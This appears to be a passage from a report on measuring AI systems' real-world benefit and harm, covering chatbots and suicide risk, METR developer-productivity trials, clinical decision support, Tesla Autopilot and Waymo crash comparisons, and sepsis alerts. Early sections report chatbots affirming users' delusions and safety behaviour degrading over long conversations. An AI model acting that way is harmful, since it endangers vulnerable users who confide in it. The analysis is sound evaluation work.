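OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. A system could handle all of these messages badly and lose only 0.05 percentage points in an average that counts every message equally. If each had 1,000 times the stakes of an ordinary message, and people relied equally on every answer, these messages would account for about a third of an average weighted by stakes and reliance. No one knows the right multiplier, but one close to 1 would be hard to defend.

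Rare emergencies are also hard to detect. Suppose an automated system flags 95% of users who show signs of suicidal intent and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. About 150 of every 100,000 weekly users show such signs. The system would flag 142 of them along with nearly 1,000 others, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. With 800 million users, it would flag more than 9 million people a week, far more than any human team could review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

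NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died. Those people could have helped if they had known. Without a chatbot to talk to, she might have told one of them, or she might have told nobody. The right comparison for judging ChatGPT's effect on her depends on which is true, and chat transcripts can't establish that.

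CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* explains that a chatbot can feed delusions by affirming or encouraging grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas. This resembles the false-premise problem in Suzgun and colleagues' news test, except that the user may return to the same premise for weeks within a single conversation and rely on the chatbot more as their beliefs become less accurate.

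### Safeguards in long conversations

The scripted messages in the ChatGPT Health study were short, but people in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. For example, it described a model that correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

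Long conversations would be riskier even without this degradation, because they contain more chances to fail. If a system responds safely to 99.5% of messages and its failures are independent, it has about a 95% chance of getting through 10 messages without a failure, but only about a 37% chance of getting through 200. The system would score 99.5% on a benchmark of single messages, however long its actual conversations are. Degradation would further lower the chance of getting through a long conversation safely, because later responses would be more likely to fail.

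OpenAI has since changed its models and product. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which can notify parents if the system detects that a teenager may be in acute distress. In October it updated its main model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that its newest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. It deliberately chose hard cases, so the models should fail less often in ordinary use. But OpenAI wrote both the test and the definition of a good answer, and answers that meet that definition don't always lead to good outcomes for users.

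More recent reports cast doubt on the protections for teenagers. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas after extensive testing. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report that the system did not send the alerts it should have. Missed alerts can do harm even if they are uncommon, because parents who expect an alert may take its absence as a sign that their child is fine and watch less closely than they would have without the feature.

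### Evidence that chatbots can help

The best evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot built for treatment. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder access to a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks and put the others on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the group with Therabot. Clinicians and researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, a safeguard that most people who confide in ChatGPT don't have. The trial compared Therabot with no new treatment, so it doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. For people who can't get a therapist, though, the realistic alternative may be no treatment.

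The evidence about suicide itself is weaker. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty of them, or 3%, said Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. They may be right, but there was no comparison group, and the survey could reach only people who were still alive and willing to answer, so it probably missed the worst outcomes. News reports and lawsuits, in turn, are likely to leave out people whom a chatbot helped.

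## Field studies of reliance on AI at work

Workplace records, unlike private chats, can show researchers how long a job took and how good the result was. Researchers can also compare workers who have AI with workers who don't. But workers often choose which jobs to give to AI, which makes their results easy to misread.

### Three measures of the same week

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks in a week and may use AI for any of them. The numbers are invented.

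| Tasks | Number | Hours each without AI | Hours each with access to AI | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixes she does by hand | 6 | 2 | 2 | She doesn't use AI |
| Small fixes she gives to AI | 2 | 2 | 3 | The AI's code fails and she redoes it |
| Large routine changes | 2 | 10 | 2 | The AI's code works |

The tasks would have taken her 36 hours without AI and took 22 with access to it, so the average effect of access was a time saving of 39%. She used AI for four of the tasks, which took 10 hours instead of 24, a saving of 58%. The AI's code worked in two of those four, so the success rate of her uses was 50%.

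An employer deciding whether to pay for AI needs to know the effect of access to it. The effect on the tasks a worker gave to AI is closer to the reliance-weighted benefit, because it leaves out work she did without relying on AI and compares the rest with her outside option. The success rate doesn't compare AI with her outside option, so it can be high when AI wastes her time and low when AI saves it.

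### METR's trial with open-source developers

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, measured the effect of access to AI in a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were open source, meaning that anyone can read the code and propose changes, and large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

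Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

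The researchers measured the effect as

average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

after adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks. Access to AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Almost everyone had expected the opposite.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before each task | −24% |
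| Developers' estimates after the study | −20% |
| Economists' forecasts | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecasts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken developers 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with AI allowed, but they thought afterward that it had taken 80. Their forecasts for tasks with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times, so they knew fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed.

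The developers were free to ignore AI. If they had cared only about speed and had known when AI would help, having access to it couldn't have slowed them down on average. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted some delay in exchange. But they also believed they had been faster, so misjudgment must explain much of the slowdown.

Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, which makes sense because they were better able to do those tasks without AI.

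Developers didn't use AI on about 16% of the recorded tasks where they could have. If access made no difference to those tasks, and they were of typical length, the 19% overall slowdown implies a slowdown of about 23% (19/0.84) on the tasks where developers did use AI.

METR (2025) tested an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself, on real issues from open-source projects. The agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the issues. When people reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand, none was ready to use as is. The agent often got the core of a change right but typically left out requirements such as documentation or tests. Its work might still have saved someone time, but the automatic score overstated how much of the job it had finished.

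The trial is good evidence that AI slowed these developers down in early 2025, but weak evidence about anyone else. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that among 96 Google engineers working on the same complex task, those with AI were about 21% faster, though the confidence interval was wide. The researchers chose the task, so the engineers weren't working on code they had known for years.

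### The tasks developers kept back

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time returning developers spent on tasks by 18% (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the time new developers spent by 4% (from 15% less to 9% more). But *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calls these results an unreliable signal of AI's current effect.

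The problem was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had kept some tasks out of the study for this reason. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

Suppose a programmer has eight small fixes and two large routine changes to make. In a trial, she must submit her tasks before a coin flip decides whether she can use AI on each one. She doesn't mind doing a small fix by hand, but she would hate to spend ten hours on a large change that AI could do in two. So she submits only the small fixes and does the large changes outside the study. Because the coin flips divide the small fixes fairly, the trial correctly measures AI's effect on them, but it doesn't measure the effect on the large changes, where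 she gains most.

| What she does | Average hours with AI allowed | Average hours without AI | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits and finishes every task | 2.2 | 3.6 | −39% |
| Keeps the large changes out of the study | 2.25 | 2.0 | +12.5% |
| Submits everything, but abandons large changes if she can't use AI | 2.2 | 2.0 | +10% |

The trial would show AI slowing her down, even though it saves her 14 hours over the whole week. The last row shows a different failure: she drops tasks after the coin flip, so the two groups are no longer comparable. This also happened in METR's trial, where one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI.

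The same thing can happen with developers as well as tasks. Those who expect the most from AI are the least willing to give it up for half their work, so they decline to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more of them to decline.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit. That is likely, but it assumes that developers can tell where AI helps most, which the first trial gives some reason to doubt. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, partially tests this assumption. The overall speedup in the second trial was about 6%, but it was 12% on tasks where developers expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the others. Their expectations were therefore correct in direction, though the difference was modest. The analysis estimates a speedup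 of 20% when its assumptions about the missing tasks and developers are deliberately chosen to favor a high answer.

Time saved can also exaggerate the benefit. Some developers told METR that they took on different kinds of tasks when they had AI. If the programmer would never have spent ten hours on each of the two large changes, AI let her finish two extra tasks in four hours, which may be worth much less than saving 16 hours.

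Assigning everyone the same task prevents participants from withholding work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) was a pilot study in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The study compares two models rather than AI with no AI. It also removes the choice of when to use AI, so it can't show whether people make that choice well.

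Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied firms' total output using records of coding, tasks and meetings from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' output of software didn't rise to match. When programmers used AI agents, their colleagues took longer to review each change, left more comments and asked for revisions more often. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* also describes a large increase in code without as large an increase in new software. A programmer's own time savings can overstate the benefit to her firm, because other people have to check what she and the AI produce.

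### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant gradually. During chats, the assistant suggested replies that workers could use, edit or ignore. The researchers compared workers who had the assistant with workers who didn't have it yet, and estimated that access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%.

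Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and gave better help. The most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their help fell slightly, perhaps because they sometimes accepted suggestions worse than what they would have written themselves. As in METR's first trial, AI was least useful to people who already knew the work well.

The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, where workers had little experience but the assistant had enough examples to be useful. A reliance-weighted outcome would look bad under the opposite pattern, in which the assistant helped these workers most with the most routine questions.

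This study is less exposed to the problem that spoiled METR's second trial, because customers decide what to ask and a worker can't hold back the chats for which she most wants AI. The 15% is the effect of having access to AI across all her chats, including those in which she ignored every suggestion.

### A safety check in Kenyan clinics

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a tool called AI Consult at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. An earlier version gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often didn't act on correct advice.

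Penda therefore redesigned the tool to check every visit automatically, so clinicians no longer had to recognize when they needed help. It runs in the background as the clinician types and shows green if it finds no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged.

Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and the study covers nearly 40,000 visits. Independent doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

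| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. They imply that, in the later period, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

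How Penda introduced the tool seems to have mattered a great deal. In the first month, clinicians received training but little follow-up. The tool also ran silently for the control group, so Penda could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly acting on them. Penda then made the tool faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the control group.

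The model was GPT-4o in both periods, so its benchmark score would have been the same. But the comparison between periods is less reliable than the comparison between groups, because Penda didn't assign coaching at random, and by March the software was better and the clinicians had more practice. The confidence intervals for diagnosis and treatment overlap between the two periods, and the reduction in errors with tests became slightly smaller. Coaching probably helped, but the study can't show how much.

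In visits with at least one red alert about the diagnosis, diagnostic errors were 31.5% lower for clinicians with the tool, about twice the overall reduction. This larger reduction may not be due to the AI alone, because clinicians with the tool also learned to avoid triggering alerts. The share of their visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while in the control group it stayed between 45% and 50%. The visits that still triggered alerts may therefore have differed between the two groups, even though Penda had assigned the clinicians at random.

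The researchers found no obvious relationship between the size of the benefit and how serious the case was, so giving serious cases more weight would probably not change the result much.

The benefit to patients is less certain. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda had follow-up answers for only about 39% of patients, and nearly all of those patients were improving, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The doctors who rated the visits saw only written records, so some of the improvement they found, especially in history-taking, may reflect better notes. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Penda's safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused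 harm.

### Do people get better results with experience?

Penda's clinicians improved with coaching, but most people have to learn to use AI by themselves. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) analyzed conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week of February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation.

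These users might have asked for easier things. The difference fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared users within the same narrow type of task, and was about 4 points when it also controlled for the model, the country and the kind of use.

Controlling for the task is the right way to test whether people have become better at a given task with Claude, but it removes any benefit users get from choosing tasks better. The fall from 5 points to 3 suggests that longer-standing users also bring more of the tasks at which Claude succeeds. If they have learned which tasks those are, they resemble the informed users in Gans's model, and their better choices should count toward their results.

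The comparison can't establish that anyone learned anything, because the people who stay may differ from the people who leave. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half of them work on things for which Claude succeeds 80% of the time, and the other half on things for which it succeeds 60% of the time, so the average is 70%. Over six months, 10 people from the first half give up, and so do 30 from the second. The 60 who remain have an average success rate of

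(40 × 80 + 20 × 60) / 60 = 73.3%

This is 3.3 points higher than for a new group of 100, though nobody's results have changed. Anthropic found a difference of about the same size. It acknowledges this survivorship bias, and also that early adopters may have been different from the start, for example because more of them were programmers. Researchers could help separate these explanations by following the same people from the day they sign up and comparing them with new users of the same model.

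Success here also means that Claude rated the conversation successful. The rating doesn't account for what happened afterward, such as whether a report impressed the user's manager or the code broke a week later. Experienced users might write clearer requests and say more plainly when they are satisfied, which could make their conversations look more successful even if the results were no better.

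People seem to match the system to the task to some extent. Among Claude.ai users, the share of conversations that used Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, rose by 1.5 percentage points for each extra $10 an hour that workers typically earn for the task. Among businesses and developers using Claude through their own software, it rose by 2.8 points. Wages are only a rough measure of stakes, but using more capable models for higher-paid tasks should slightly raise the reliance-weighted outcome.

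Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and they did so more often when a request needed more expertise. They may have been sensibly cautious, or the first answers to those requests may have been worse.

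### Research tasks that agents finish unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in November, gives success rates for work that the company's own researchers hand to AI agents. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Agents' success rates differ widely by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users.

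OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March doesn't measure only the agents' improvement. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall success rate rises from about 30% to 47%, even though the agents are no better at either. The agents very likely did improve, but the overall rate combines their progress with researchers' growing skill at choosing what to hand over, and researchers benefit from both.

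OpenAI's figures also depend on how it counts successes. For an earlier post, in September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The November figures count only tasks that agents finished without intervention and use an updated method, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

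Even an accurate success rate doesn't show how much time the agents save. If a task would take a researcher T minutes, the agent succeeds with probability p, and she spends c minutes explaining the task and checking the result, her average saving is

pT − c

For a three-hour task with a 25% success rate, she saves 25 minutes on average if c is 20 minutes, and loses 15 minutes if c is an hour. Delegating coding tasks that the AI usually fails can therefore be worthwhile if failures are easy to spot. Monitoring has a much higher success rate, but the formula leaves out the days of computing that a missed problem could waste before anyone notices.

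OpenAI's researchers clearly value the agents. In a survey of 101 people described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Interviewees still criticized the agents' judgment about research. METR's developers were also enthusiastic and misjudged their own speed, but they used much weaker tools, so their mistake isn't strong evidence against the OpenAI researchers' view. A trial that withheld agents from a random half of tasks could test that view, if people who value agents this highly were willing to include the tasks that matter most to them.

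## Adjusting for when a system is used: driving and hospital alarms

Drivers choose when to switch on a driver-assistance system, just as programmers choose which tasks to give an AI agent. Drivers mostly use these systems on freeways, which have no intersections or pedestrians and fewer crashes per mile. A low crash rate may therefore be due more to the roads than to the system. Exposure adjustment means allowing for the conditions in which people used each system before comparing outcomes.

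### How a worse system can have fewer crashes

In this invented example, the system is more dangerous than a human driver on both kinds of road.

| Driver | Crashes per million freeway miles | Crashes per million city miles | Share of miles on freeways | Crashes per million miles overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 1.2 | 5.0 | 90% | 1.58 |
| Human | 1.0 | 4.0 | 30% | 3.10 |

The system crashes 20% more often on freeways and 25% more often in cities, but it has 49% fewer crashes per mile overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

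There are two ways to correct the comparison. One is to apply the human's mix of roads to the system, which raises its crash rate to 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.86, about 25% above the human's. This estimates what would happen if people used the system for all their driving. The other is to apply the system's mix to the human, which lowers the human rate to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.30, so the system's 1.58 is about 22% higher. This shows whether the system helped on the roads where people did use it.

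The system's users do have only 1.58 crashes per million miles while using it, so weighting its record by reliance wouldn't reveal the problem. The comparison uses the wrong outside option. Without the system, these people would have driven themselves on the same easy roads, at 1.30 crashes per million miles.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla began publishing quarterly crash rates in 2018. It reported them separately for cars using Autopilot, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road, and for cars using only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) re-analyzed the reports from July 2018 to March 2021.

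Tesla didn't break its figures down by road type, so Goodall estimated the effect from other studies. In a study of 28 cars, most of them Teslas, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of manually driven miles. In a national study of 3,500 drivers, people did 28% of their driving on freeways and crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads.

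If a freeway mile counts as 1 unit of risk and any other mile as 2.01, an average Autopilot mile has 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01, or 1.071 units. An average mile in the national study has 1.727. Adjusting Autopilot's crash rate to the national mix of roads therefore multiplies it by 1.727/1.071, or about 1.61. The rate for active safety features alone hardly changes, because drivers already used them on close to the national mix of roads.

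| Crashes per 100 million miles, average of 11 quarters | As reported | Adjusted for road type |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 27.6 | 44.6 |
| Active safety features only | 48.7 | 49.4 |
| Autopilot's advantage | 43% | 10% |

In two quarters of 2019, the adjusted rate was higher with Autopilot than without it.

Goodall also adjusted for age. Tesla owners were concentrated between 50 and 70, and few were young drivers, who crash most. Adjusting to the age mix of all US drivers raised the crash rates by about 11%. This doesn't affect the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, because Goodall assumed the same owners did both, but it would affect a comparison between Teslas and other cars. Goodall couldn't make that comparison because Tesla's definition of a crash didn't match the national data.

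The 10% figure is much less certain than it looks because it depends on the assumed ratio of 2.01. That ratio covers all crashes serious enough to report to the police. If only severe crashes were included, the ratio would be 1.83 and Autopilot's advantage about 15%. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, and in the national study airbags deployed slightly more often per mile on freeways than elsewhere. If the adjustment used the ratio for airbag crashes, it would not shrink Autopilot's advantage at all. But the study covered only about 34 million miles and recorded roughly nine airbag crashes, so Goodall had good reason to use a broader category.

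Road type is also a crude measure of difficulty. Drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, which are riskier than staying in a lane. Tesla attributed a crash to Autopilot if the driver had switched it off less than five seconds earlier, but this only partly corrects the problem. Tesla later revised its past figures, as Goodall (2023) describes in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, and the software has changed since 2021. The re-analysis therefore can't show how safe Autopilot is now, though it does show that the reported 43% was not a reliable measure of Autopilot's contribution.

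### Matching Waymo's miles

Waymo runs taxis with no human driver. Adjusting for where and when its cars drive generally makes its safety record look better compared with that of human drivers, because its cars spend more of their time than other cars do in busy areas and late at night, when people crash more.

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, all of them Waymo employees, divided each area into cells of about 1.3 square kilometers. They calculated how often people crash per mile in each cell, then averaged those rates according to where Waymo drives:

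matched human rate = Σmλ / Σm

Here m is Waymo's mileage in a cell and λ is the human crash rate there. This is the second of the two corrections in the invented example, because it weights human crash rates by how much Waymo drives in each place.

In San Francisco, matching raised human drivers' rate of police-reported crashes by 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. The rate rose 21% in Los Angeles and 14% in the Phoenix area. But Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in one neighborhood, the Sunset, which has relatively few crashes. At that stage the matched rate was below the citywide rate, so comparing Waymo with the whole city would have made it look safer relative to human drivers than it should have.

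Waymo's researchers have since adjusted for time as well. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, uses hourly traffic data to match human driving to the places and times of 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. Between midnight and 4 a.m., people's crash rates were 2 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends, depending on the kind of crash. People driving at Waymo's places and times would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than those people would have (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%).

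Without matching, the reduction would have been between 69% and 75%. The adjustment changes the size of Waymo's advantage but doesn't reverse it. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that the company's cars were in 359 fewer injury crashes than matched human drivers would have been, and that 189 of those avoided crashes would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

The latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo reports about 180 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected of human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. The comparison adjusts for location but not time of day, so it may understate Waymo's advantage.

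Waymo also adjusts in the other direction, raising the human crash rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. This is reasonable, but the 32% is a national estimate and may not fit every city. Without this adjustment, the 82% would fall to about 74%.

#### Independent checks

Waymo's own staff did all of these analyses, though Waymo publishes the data others need to repeat them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, made a separate comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

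The second figure required more judgment because companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers decided case by case which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. Only 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes qualified, which leaves the results for individual cities uncertain. Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

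*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types because mileage data are missing. Its results agree with Waymo's finding of especially large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but this kind of comparison can't show how often the cars crash.

#### What the matching leaves out

Matching by time of day is harder to interpret than matching by place. People crash more at 2 a.m. partly because it is dark and partly because more of them are drunk or tired. A driverless car has to cope with the dark and with other people's drunk driving, but it doesn't get drunk or tired. Matching by the hour raises the human benchmark crash rate for both reasons, so it compares Waymo with people who are driving worse as well as driving in harder conditions.

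That comparison is right for estimating Waymo's effect on total crashes, if its cars replace typical drivers at those hours. It is less useful to a passenger whose alternative is a sober taxi driver. TechSpot similarly criticized the IIHS study because its average for human drivers includes people who are distracted, tired or impaired. Waymo acknowledges that a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers would be informative, but there are no public data on those drivers' crashes and mileage.

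The comparison with human drivers also doesn't adjust for weather. Waymo's cars don't operate in the heaviest rain and fog, and there are no data on how much people drive in such conditions. Waymo also hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

Waymo's crash comparison also leaves out freeways. Its cars have had trouble there, even though people have 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic. Waymo then stopped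 freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

The 82% covers different roads, so the ban doesn't contradict it. But the ban shows how a long, good record can include very little evidence about a rare condition. Suppose one freeway mile in 10,000 runs through an active construction zone. Ten million freeway miles would include only 1,000 such miles. Even if the cars handled every one of them correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 per 1,000 construction-zone miles, and a fleet that later drove 100 million freeway miles could fail up to 30 times. An injury-crash rate also leaves out cars that enter a closed lane without hurting anyone, so it can stay low even as the danger grows.

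### Alarms that come after the doctor

The value of a hospital alarm depends most on whether the staff already know about the problem. Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a medical records software company, developed a model that became one of the most widely used sepsis alarms in the country. It scored each patient's risk every 20 minutes using their medical record.

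That record includes what doctors do, and a doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood test and antibiotics. If the model treats those orders as signs of sepsis, it raises the patient's risk score and sends an alert. A test that accepts any alert during the patient's stay would count this one as a success, even though the doctor acted first. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the model's inputs.

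Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered at the University of Michigan's hospital. They studied 77,582 hospital stays between 2018 and 2020. Patients developed sepsis in 4.9% of them. They scored the model on its predictions over the whole stay, then only on those made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Finally, they excluded predictions made after staff had first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis). In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

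| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looks good over the whole hospital stay, with an AUC above the 0.5 expected from guessing. But only about 5% of the patients it flagged before staff acted went on to develop sepsis, the same share as if the hospital had flagged patients at random.

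Leakage doesn't explain the whole decline. Predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model because there is less information to go on. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell between the second and third tests, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell more, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that Epic's model depended more on what the staff had done.

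The last test may also be a little too harsh. It uses each patient's highest score up to the cutoff, so a longer stay gives more chances for a high score. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of arriving, while a patient who never had sepsis or any of the orders could accumulate scores until discharge. This might help explain an AUC below 0.5. An alert after a blood culture could also still be useful, because ordering a test doesn't mean a doctor has decided on treatment. But when the researchers set the cutoff at the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUC was only 0.55.

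Even a model that perfectly predicted the formal onset of sepsis might alert clinicians too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics seven hours before sepsis began under a definition that many models are trained to predict. An alert three hours before that onset would count as early in a test, but it would come four hours after these clinicians wanted to begin treatment.

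Epic objected to the Michigan findings. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had studied the same model with different ways of responding to its alerts, and had published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. This is possible, because an alert that gives doctors no new information might still prompt them to act faster. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis didn't get antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used the model. All of this concerns the version that Michigan was using by 2020, so it would be unfair to judge a later version by these figures, but a hospital considering one should ask how accurate the predictions it makes before staff act are.

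The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. The gap is therefore negative here, because the model was less accurate where sepsis was more common.

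## Language-model tests built from real use

Waymo's researchers could match human crash rates to the places where its cars drive only because the cars had already driven there. A company deciding whether to release a new language model has no record of that model in use, but it can test the model on questions people asked the previous one.

### Replaying old conversations

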